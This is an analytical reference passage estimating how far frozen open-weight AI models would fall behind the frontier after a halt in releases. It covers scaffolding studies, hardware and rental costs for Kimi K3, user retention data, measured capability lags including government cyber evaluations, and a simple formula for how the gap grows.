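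Agents can recover from some mistakes because they sometimes notice and fix them, but elaborate scaffolds don't automatically make long tasks manageable. The testing organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial scaffolds with METR's own simpler ones, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Neither commercial scaffold was significantly better. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code also barely changed its time horizon. However, the commercial scaffolds are mainly for people who check in on the work, and METR's tests ran without human help.

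### Do weaker models gain more?

A scaffold narrows the gap between an old model and a new one only if it adds more points to the old model.

Several studies have tried one scaffold on weaker and stronger models. In *StarHarness* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeatedly revise a scaffold for three kinds of office and IT work, then tried the revised scaffold unchanged on other models. Many of the revisions were mundane, such as removing empty fields that could make a server reject a command. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) developed a scaffold with a weaker Qwen model and also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in it. *TTHE* (2026) transferred a scaffold developed with a DeepSeek model to two other models, using a small set of database questions called BIRD.

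| Tasks | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench (computer failures) | Qwen3.5-27B: 25.6 → 70.0 | GPT-5.5: 50.8 → 78.7 | 25.2 | 8.7 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (IT service desk) | Qwen3.6-27B: 18.2 → 38.8 | GPT-5.5: 37.8 → 48.5 | 19.6 | 9.7 |
| AutomationBench (finance) | Qwen3.6-27B: 48.2 → 75.5 | GPT-5.5: 59.6 → 84.9 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Tasks in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* | Qwen: 29.2 → 78.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 84.4 → 93.6 | 55.2 | 15.6 |
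| BIRD (databases) | MiMo V2.5: 32.0 → 56.0 | GPT-5.5: 36.0 → 68.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

*Scores are percentages and gaps are in percentage points.*

The gap narrowed in four of the five comparisons, partly because some tests leave strong models little room to improve. A model that starts at 84% can't gain 49 points, so it also helps to compare the share of failures that each scaffold removed. On ITBench, scaffolding removed 60% of the Qwen model's failures and 57% of GPT-5.5's. By this measure, the weaker model improved more on three of the five sets of tasks and less on AutomationBench and BIRD.

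Repeated attempts can help old models catch up with the frontier on tasks almost within their reach, but can widen the gap on harder ones. With 50 independent attempts and a perfect checker, the gap between the model with a 5% chance per attempt and one with a 60% chance shrinks from 55 points to 8. On harder problems, the weaker model might have a 0.1% chance per attempt and the stronger one a 5% chance. Fifty attempts would then raise their success rates to about 5% and 92%, so the gap would grow from 5 points to 87.

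An old model in a good scaffold can beat a newer one in a poor scaffold. On ITBench, Qwen3.5-27B in a better scaffold scored 19 points above GPT-5.5's original score. Xia and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in their scaffold scored 76.4% on a programming test, compared with 74.0% for GPT-6 Astra in a plain one. The difference is fewer than three tasks out of 113, and they did not run Astra in their scaffold. A leading actor that wanted to keep its advantage could adopt the better scaffold too.

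Stronger models might eventually need less help from scaffolds because they can work out good procedures themselves. Scaffolds would then narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models. But *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on ARC-AGI-3 with procedures written specially for the benchmark.

The leading actor can also train its model to work with a particular scaffold. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own toolkit than in a general scaffold. Two open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, improved by 10.6% and 8.6% in the same toolkit. The comparison covered only ten scenarios. People could also fine-tune old weights for a new scaffold, but not for one that the leading actor kept private. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, the scores that model makers reported with their own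 scaffolds were 2–4% above the best results with open-source ones. That suggests private scaffolds give a small advantage, though companies report settings that suit their models.

Frontier progress can also help old models indirectly, because a strong model can write scaffolds for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with the best scaffold built by a stronger model outscored the full GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four tests. After a halt, someone with access to a closed model could have it write scaffolds for Kimi K3 and publish them. The leading actor might forbid this, but it couldn't easily withdraw the code once others had copied it.

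Narrowing the gap matters most to a company competing with the leading actor for the same customers. A hospital that wants an old model to summarise patient records more accurately benefits from a better scaffold even if frontier models improve just as much.

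## Who can run old weights, and do people keep using them?

A better scaffold helps a hospital only if the hospital can run the model inside it. The largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware, which most organisations would have to rent. Smaller models run on computers that many people already own. It is harder to say whether people would keep running either kind, because most users have left old models quickly, usually for newer open ones.

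### The hardware for 2.8 trillion parameters

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep them in the fast memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Nvidia's H200, a common accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of this memory. A standard server holds eight H200s, with 1.13 terabytes in total, so K3 needs two servers for its weights alone, not counting the working memory it uses while running.

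The real files are a little larger because Moonshot stored some parts of the model at 16 bits. AMD (2026), which makes accelerators, measured them at 1.56 terabytes. The table shows what this size means for several set-ups.

| Accelerators | Total memory | Left over after K3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 141 GB | 1.13 TB | Does not fit |
| 8 × 192 GB | 1.54 TB | Just fails to fit |
| 16 × 141 GB | 2.26 TB | 0.70 TB |
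| 8 × 309 GB | 2.47 TB | 0.91 TB |

AMD ran K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips and checked the model's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems, but made no claims about speed. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing provider, advises at least about 2 terabytes. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving many customers.

In almost every layer, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. All 896 have to stay in fast memory because each layer selects the experts for a token only when it processes that token.

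K3 would run slowly if its experts stayed on a disk. By AMD's figures, the experts take up 1,446 gigabytes, and each token uses one fifty-sixth of them, or about 26 gigabytes. A fast solid-state drive that reads 10 gigabytes per second would need 2.6 seconds to fetch them for each token, so an answer of 700 tokens, or about 500 words, would take half an hour. AMD's eight accelerators can read the same amount from their own memory in less than a thousandth of a second. A patient hobbyist could therefore run K3 from a disk for an occasional question, but not as an agent that writes hundreds of thousands of tokens.

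A busy server also uses most of the experts at once. If 64 people each generate a token at the same moment, and each token picks its experts at random, the 64 tokens together will use about 68% of the experts in each layer. Sharing is efficient because the server can read an expert once and use it for everyone who needs it.

### What it costs to run one copy

Rental prices vary by chip, provider and contract length. The table uses an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, as does the earlier estimate for INTELLECT-3.

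| Use | Accelerators | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of K3, always on | 16 | $48 | $420,000 |
| One copy, 40 hours a week | 16 | $48 | $100,000 |
| Moonshot's minimum for serving customers | 64 | $192 | $1.7 million |

A large newspaper or a university could afford to run one copy, which would cost 75 cents per person per hour if 64 people used it at once. A small charity could rent the servers for a few days to work through a set of documents.

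Another option is to buy slower hardware. Sixteen of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers together have just over 2 terabytes of memory and would cost about $64,000 at their launch price of $3,999 each. They would run K3 much more slowly than data-centre chips, and linking sixteen of them takes some skill.

Spheron, which rents out accelerators, estimates that K3 would need about 6 terabytes of memory to run at 16 bits. It also estimates that full fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model, takes about four times as much memory as running a model. Full fine-tuning of K3 would therefore need roughly 24 terabytes, or 172 accelerators with 141 gigabytes each. Many organisations that could run K3 would be limited to training an adapter or using a derivative made by someone else.

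### Models that fit on one graphics card

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits with 18.5 gigabytes left for working memory.

In 2025 Epoch AI found that one such card, then available for under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The best open models of any size trailed the frontier by about four months in early 2026. The figures have different dates and measures, but they suggest that people who can't afford a data centre fall behind by months rather than years. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

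*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads. Automatic software tests inflate that share, but the lower cost and greater convenience of small models probably explain much of it.

Small models have kept improving mainly because developers kept releasing better ones. Ahmad Osman forecasts that by late 2027 a new, more efficient model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, a large model from Z.ai whose own weights will still be too big for the card (AI Engineer, 2026). A full halt would allow such a release, because the new model would be well behind the frontier by then. But a developer that had stopped publishing its large models might stop publishing small ones too. Outsiders would then have to train a small old model on a large one's answers.

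Waiting for bigger gaming cards would take much longer. Nvidia's top gaming card had 24 gigabytes of memory in 2020 and 32 in 2025. K3 needs about 49 times the 2025 amount. If memory kept growing at the same rate, it would take nearly 60 years for K3 to fit on one card.

### Cheaper chips and ageing software

Renting should become cheaper even if the weights never change. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the $48 hourly cost of running K3 would drop to about $8 after five years. An organisation that couldn't afford K3 at the time of the halt might be able to run it later.

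People who keep using one old model could expect smaller price falls than in the past. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but part of that fall came from new models that did the same work with fewer parameters.

The price of renting chips could also rise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Moonshot ran short of capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, Scientific American reported. People who wanted to run an old model would bid for chips against companies that could earn more by using those chips to run a newer model.

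New chips also don't automatically run old models. An inference program has to support every kind of calculation the model uses, and programmers write its fastest routines for particular chips. K3 has several unusual components that need their own code. AMD's instructions call for eleven additional settings and a software package dated 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights.

Someone who wanted to run K3 in 2035 could keep using that package on a server from 2026 until the server broke down. To use newer chips, they would need new routines. Programmers could begin with slow, general-purpose code and then speed up the parts that mattered most. They would also need a record of how the original performed, because a small mistake in the new code could make the answers worse without stopping the program. That record could be a set of test questions with K3's original scores, which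 would be easy to archive.

Chip makers do much of this work for popular new models because it helps them sell chips. They would have less reason to do it for an old model if most paying customers had moved to closed ones. But volunteers could give each old model more attention if they no longer had to support new open ones every month.

Many people already fail to update the software that runs their models. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for the year to February 2026, looking for publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for using open models on one's own machine. The most common version dated from 2024 and lacked the fix for a flaw that could let attackers run their own code. For each of five security flaws they tracked, fewer than 3% of the affected addresses stayed online with the fix installed.

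The scan found only servers whose owners had left them open to the internet, so it probably picked up the most careless owners. Still, old models evidently keep working for a long time without maintenance. This helps their owners, but it also helps anyone who wants to break in. A newspaper that used an open, unmaintained server to investigate a powerful company would put its sources at risk.

### How many copies each side can run

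The leading actor can run far more copies of any model than its challengers can. If it has a one-gigawatt data centre and each accelerator uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, it can run about 667,000 accelerators. That is enough for nearly 42,000 copies of K3, at 16 accelerators each. A hundred universities running one copy each all year would together spend $42 million. The leading actor would presumably also use its chips to run a better model than K3.

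Use of AI is already concentrated. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) cites Google's statement that it processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month and estimates the world total at 5 to 7 quadrillion. Google's share would then be between 46% and 64%. This shows how much one company can run, but not that Google has half of the world's most capable AI, because many of those tokens probably come from small, cheap models.

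Challengers who rent servers also need a company willing to rent to them. A cloud company can turn away a customer without a government order. Amazon did so in January 2021, when it stopped hosting the social network Parler, which took the site offline. Some cloud companies, including Google, also develop frontier models, so the leading actor might own the servers its challengers depend on.

Even people who run their own models often do it on rented machines. In the Ollama scan, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of all observations. The largest, Alibaba Cloud, had less than 10%, and the servers were spread over 157 countries and regions, so no single company could have removed them all. But this spread mostly helps keep small models available, such as SmolLM2, the most common model in the scan, which had 135 million parameters and would run almost anywhere. K3 needs servers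 that far fewer companies offer.

### How quickly people move on

In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) looked at whether lasting communities form around models on Hugging Face. They collected data on 1.12 million models from May 2022 to December 2024, along with every public comment and proposed change. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or proposed changes.

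Among models with some activity, that activity lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. The researchers also aligned longer-lived models by the date of their first comment and found that activity typically peaked early and fell to a low level after about 50 days. Communities with more than a hundred contributors declined especially consistently, which is the opposite of what usually happens with successful open-source software.

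People often moved to newer models as a group. Choksi and colleagues followed models made for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its computers. Each release brought a burst of comments before discussion moved to the next. They saw similar migrations in groups interested in art, finance and role-playing. The whole site had nearly nine times as many comments in the last three months of the data as in the first three, so people were losing interest in particular models, not in open models generally.

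Comments are a poor measure of use, however. Many came from people having trouble getting a model to run. Once they solved the problem, they could have used the model every day for years without commenting again.

Borri and colleagues had better data on use, from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than four hundred models. They counted 11.5 million cases between January 2024 and January 2026 in which an account tried an open-weight model for the first time. The account was still using the same model in the twelfth week in only 4.8% of those cases, slightly below the 5.4% for closed models.

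OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, and the average account used more than five. Accounts probably tried many of these models only briefly. A hospital that has connected a model to its records would be much slower to switch.

Some groups do stay longer. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's records, found that about 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month. Both models are closed. The study attributes this to some users finding the first model that can do a particular job well enough, building their work around it and having little reason to switch.

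If that is right, the models released in 2026 may keep their users longer than earlier ones did. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but *State of AI* found that role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models. People can easily switch models for these uses.

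### Old models that people still use

Lambert and Brand's figures for Meta's Llama show how much the answer depends on the measure. They combined download counts from Hugging Face with OpenRouter's monthly lists of the ten most-used open models. They also counted new derivatives with more than five downloads whose makers named the original model.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
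| Llama's share of tokens on OpenRouter | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (August 2025) |
| Llama's share of new derivatives | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| Llama's total downloads | 324 million (September 2025) | 476 million (March 2026) |

Llama's share on OpenRouter was recorded as zero because none of its models remained in the top ten, so some people may still have been using them there. People and automatic programs downloaded Llama models another 152 million times in six months, although Meta had released few new models in the past year, and developers kept making derivatives of them. Customers who have adapted a model to their needs would lose more by switching than those who rent one by the token, who can switch in minutes.

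Automatic downloads inflate these counts, but a company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees adds only one.

The Ollama scan avoids this problem by recording which models are installed. Xu and colleagues found Llama 3 and Mistral on at least one server on 360 of the 362 days with data. The typical model appeared on only 18 days. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, so people still had it on their servers almost two years later. The scan could not measure how often they used it.

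Image generators have stayed in use particularly long. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022 and was still among the most downloaded models years later, even after its original page disappeared. It runs on cheap graphics cards, and hobbyists have made thousands of adapters for specific styles and characters. Adapters for version 1.5 don't work with SDXL, the larger model that followed in 2023, so people with big collections have a reason to keep using the older model.

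People then built derivatives of SDXL too, such as Pony Diffusion and Illustrious, and made new adapters for them. They kept making these adapters after FLUX.1, a newer and larger open model, came out in August 2024. Choksi and colleagues also found lasting communities around Stable Diffusion 1.4 and OrangeMix, an anime-style derivative that one person maintained.

People may not keep using old language models for as long as old image models. Someone who likes the pictures an old model draws gains little from a more intelligent one, but a programmer notices immediately when a new model can fix bugs that the old one can't. A better comparison for old language models may be specialised models that do one job well enough. OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper-large-v2 and Geneformer, which analyses gene activity, were among the ten models with the most sustained communities in the study by Choksi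 and colleagues.

### Would users stay if no newer open model came?

Most of the people in these studies could leave an old open model for a better open one. On OpenRouter, Chinese open models replaced Llama, and the MLX users moved to the newest releases. A full halt would remove that option. Users would have to choose between keeping an old open model and moving to a closed one, so past rates of abandonment are weak evidence of what they would do.

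Suppose 10% of a model's users leave each month, and of every ten who leave, eight switch to a newer open model and two leave for other reasons. If new releases stopped, the eight who would have switched might stay, or some of them might move to closed models instead.

| What happens | Users who leave each month | Users left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| New open models keep arriving | 10% | 8% |
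| After a halt, half of the eight move to closed models | 6% | 23% |
| After a halt, all eight stay | 2% | 62% |

Whether people keep using old open models would depend on why they chose them. According to Borri and colleagues, open models accounted for 48% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of April 2026 but only 15% of spending. Many of their users presumably chose them for their low price and would switch if a closed model became cheap enough. Users who want to keep their data private, or can't risk losing access, would have a stronger reason to stay.

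An organisation could also use a closed model every day and keep an old open one in reserve. It would need servers and staff who still knew how to set the old model up. If the leading actor cut off many customers at once, they might all try to rent servers in the same week.

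## How fast does the frozen stock fall behind?

An old model kept in reserve loses some of its value whenever the leading actor gets a better one. In 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly two to seven months behind the best closed ones on most published measures. After a full halt in open-weight releases, that lag would grow by about a month every month, minus any gains from improving the old weights. If frontier progress sped up, the gap in capability would widen faster.

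### The lag while releases continue

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months. The difference in score averaged 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

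These two averages don't seem to match. The frontier has lately risen by about 15 ECI points a year, so 8 points should take more than six months. The mismatch arises mainly because Epoch AI used a lenient test for when an open model had caught up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months, which fits the 8 points. The frontier also moves in jumps, so a new closed model can add several points to the gap overnight, while the lag in months grows only gradually as time passes.

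The lag had been slightly shorter before. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average of three months and 7 points.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also puts the lag at about three months, as of 3 December 2026. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so it grew by a day each day over the next 29 days. After a full halt, the lag of the whole frozen stock would grow in the same way.

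Raschka and Epoch AI measure the lag from different dates. Suppose a closed model comes out in January, a better one replaces it in April, and an open model matches the January model in June. Raschka would count five months from the January model's release, while Epoch AI would count two months from its last day in the lead, in April.

Raschka's figures also allow a rough estimate of the lag if only Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and it became the best American open-weight model, 175 days behind the closed frontier. If American developers kept releasing models about as far behind as Ergo, the lag would settle at around six months instead of growing without limit. That is a guess from a single model, and American developers might fall further behind without Chinese open models to learn from.

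The lag could also grow even if releases continue. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could soon trail by nine months, up from the previous range of three to six months. It attributes this to tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and to Anthropic making it harder for others to train on its models' answers. On a different index, from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed that index in ways that slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing, and an 18-point gap doesn't convert directly into months.

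### Where open models are further behind

Developers can practise for a public benchmark because they can see what kind of questions it contains. Epoch AI warns that its own figure may be too low for this reason, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep secret. Across about 110 comparisons on 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Some of the gap on private tests may come from poor hosting, because testers who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside companies, whose set-ups sometimes make a model slightly worse.

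WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks, has models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it. OpenAI's o1-preview set a new top score in September 2024, and no open model had matched it 11 months later. On broader indexes, DeepSeek-R1 caught up with early versions of o1 much sooner.

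Cybersecurity tests give a clearer picture because government testers run open and closed models on the same private tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading open models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

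AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and because a model may get stuck either by lacking a particular skill or by losing track of a long task.

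The open models were much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices:

| Test | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the network attack (100 million tokens) | Claude Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| A short task that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

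One attempt with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so extra attempts could make up for part of the lag on work that a program can check.

Kimi K3 came out shortly afterwards and did better than GLM-5.2, but it was still well behind. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the main results:

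| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average progress in the 32-step network attack | 11 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models finished it six or seven times out of ten. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capability, so the American figures are closer to what the leading actor itself could use than to what its customers get.

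On Raschka's general index, K3 was only 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, so its cyber skills were unusually weak for such a capable model. The Decoder links this weakness to the American accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's closed model Fable. Anthropic blocks answers to advanced hacking requests, so if the accusation is true, K3 could not have learned from the answers that were blocked. The weakness could also come from Moonshot putting less effort into cybersecurity.

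Open models still lagged on cyber in November. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

All of these lags arose while open developers could still learn from newer closed models and put the lessons into their next release.

### Jumps at the frontier

An average lag is a poor guide to how much others would lose if the halt came just before a big advance. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into an early era of scaling up, an era of reasoning models that began with o1-preview, and an era of agents that began with Claude Opus 4.5. In each, a closed developer jumped ahead and others worked out how it had done so. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, which came out around the same time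 as Opus 4.5. They conclude that catching up takes half as long in each new era.

That finding is compatible with a steady lag of four months, though it sounds more optimistic. Cloutier and colleagues count from the release of the first closed model of each era, and by the time an open model matches it, closed developers have usually released something better. Cloutier and colleagues also preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their own set of benchmarks.

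How far open models fall behind could depend heavily on the date of the halt. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B seven weeks before o1-preview. A full halt between the two would have left everyone else with the best pre-reasoning model and no open example of how to build a reasoning model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a similar jump in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts it about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index. A halt the day before its release would have left open models much further behind than the average lag suggested.

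The leading actor can also use its best models before the public sees them. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended, and they estimate a gap of 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable. With a 114-day gap, an open model four months behind the best public model could be nearly eight months behind the leading actor's best internal model.

### A simple formula for the gap

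The following formula is this reference's own simplification, not a published forecast. It estimates the gap between the best old model and the frontier after a full halt:

gap = L + (1 − φ) × s × t

- L is the lag in months at the time of the halt.
- t is the number of months since the halt.
- s is the speed of frontier progress compared with its pace at the halt. If progress is twice as fast, s = 2.
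- φ is the carry-over share, the fraction of the frontier's later progress that people can also obtain from old weights. If φ = 0, the old models stay as they are. If φ = 1, they keep up.

The result is a gap measured in months of progress at the pace before the halt. If that pace continues and the old models don't improve, the gap equals the ordinary lag, which is how long ago the frontier was at the old models' level. If the frontier speeds up, the gap is larger than the lag. For example, suppose an old model started four months behind and the frontier has moved twice as fast since the halt (s = 2). A year after the halt, the model is at a level the frontier reached 16 months ago, but the gap is 28 months, because the frontier has made two years' progress in that year.

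Time horizons make these gaps easier to picture. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months at the pre-halt pace, it is 2^(gap ÷ 4) times as long as the old model's, with the gap measured in months. The table gives figures for one year after a halt.

| Assumption | L | φ | s | Gap in months | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace continues and old models don't improve | 4 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
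| A quarter of the progress carries over | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 13 | 9.5 |
| Half of the progress carries over | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 5.7 |
| The frontier moves twice as fast | 4 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 128 |
| The halt comes when open models are nine months behind | 9 | 0 | 1 | 21 | 38 |

With L = 4, the frontier's time horizon is already twice as long as the frozen stock's on the day of the halt. The starting lag adds the same number of months to the gap however long the halt lasts, so it matters less over time, while the frontier's speed and the carry-over share matter more every month.

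The ratios also depend heavily on the doubling time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study in which time horizons for hacking tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, time horizons grow 7-fold over a 16-month gap, rather than 16-fold.

ECI scores, which don't rely on time horizons, give a similar picture. With a starting gap of 8 points and progress of 15 points a year, the best old model would be about 23 points behind a year after a halt. That is about the difference between the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025.

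Past scores allow a rough check. Suppose all open releases had stopped at the end of May 2025. The best open model then, an updated DeepSeek-R1, scored 142 in Epoch AI's data, and OpenAI's o3 was ahead with 147. By late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 159. If nobody had improved R1, the gap would have grown from 5 points to 17 in 11 months. Developers actually kept releasing open models, and the latest, Kimi K2.6, scored 152, so the gap was only about 8 points.

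### How much progress carries over to old weights?

Nobody has measured φ directly. A proper test would give several teams a year to improve a set of open models without help from any newer model, then compare the results with the frontier on private benchmarks. Evidence from earlier model improvements suggests only a range.

Llama 3.1 405B is the best example for calculating φ, the share of later progress that further training recovers. On tests of mathematics and science, Nvidia's further training recovered about seven of the nine months of progress since Llama's release, so φ was nearly 0.8. By the time of Nous Research's version four months later, φ had fallen to a little over 0.5. For general knowledge, φ was close to zero.

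These figures are too high for a full halt, because both companies used a later open release, DeepSeek-R1, as a teacher. But the case shows that a big advance at the frontier can sometimes carry over to older open weights. The step from GPT-4o to o1 came largely from a new way of training a model to reason, and companies could use similar methods on weights that were already public. An advance that depended on a larger network or better pretraining data would have been much harder to copy.

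Outsiders also have to find out how the new method works. DeepSeek published how it trained R1 along with the weights. If developers stopped releasing both their weights and their research, φ would probably fall, even though the old models would be just as easy to train.

Better scaffolds affect φ only where they are part of the frontier's progress. If the leading actor's systems improve partly because of software that others can use with old weights, that part of the progress carries over, but improvements from the new weights do not. In most comparisons of scaffolds, weaker models gained more points, which suggests that a good deal of software progress carries over, at least on tasks not far beyond the old model.

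Extra computing time can also raise results a lot. In the Lyptus Research study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon for hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when testers gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the study's doubling time. The model itself did not change, so someone with an old open model might get a similar boost by giving it more tokens. But the leading actor can do the same, so the gap might not shrink.

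A constant φ probably overstates how much people can gain from old weights over several years, because many improvements can be made only once. Suppose people can gain a total of seven months from old weights, all soon after the halt. The gap is then L + s × t − 7. The table compares this with a constant φ of 0.25, using L = 4 and s = 1.

| Time since the halt | Gap with a constant φ of 0.25 | Gap with a one-off gain of seven months | φ implied by the one-off gain |
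|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 months | 9 months | 0.58 |
| 2 years | 22 months | 21 months | 0.29 |
| 4 years | 40 months | 45 months | 0.15 |

The one-off gain looks better at first, but the constant share overtakes it after 28 months. Cursor's experience with Kimi K2.5 fits between the two, since a second round of training still helped but took far more compute. A φ between 0 and 0.5 therefore seems reasonable for the first year or two after a full halt. It would be higher for programming and mathematics than for everything else.

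### Could frontier progress speed up?

AI models now help develop their successors. If this makes the next model arrive sooner, and that model speeds up work on the one after it, progress will compound. The value of s would then keep rising after the halt.

Suppose the pace of progress rises smoothly and doubles every year. After y years, the frontier will have made this many months of progress at the old pace:

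12 × (2^y − 1) ÷ ln 2

Two years would bring about 52 months of progress instead of 24 (12 × 3 ÷ ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69). The table adds a starting lag of four months.

| Time since the halt | Gap at a steady pace, φ = 0 | Gap if the pace doubles yearly, φ = 0 | Gap if the pace doubles yearly, φ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 months | 21 months | 17 months |
| 2 years | 28 months | 56 months | 43 months |
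| 3 years | 40 months | 125 months | 95 months |

Compounding makes little difference in the first year but is the main factor by the third. This is still true with a carry-over share of 0.25, because the other three-quarters of the progress keeps speeding up.

Recent scores somewhat support the idea that progress is accelerating. The frontier rose by about 12 ECI points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Less than seven months later, on 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI, which is 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro. Taken at face value, these scores imply that the pace more than doubled.

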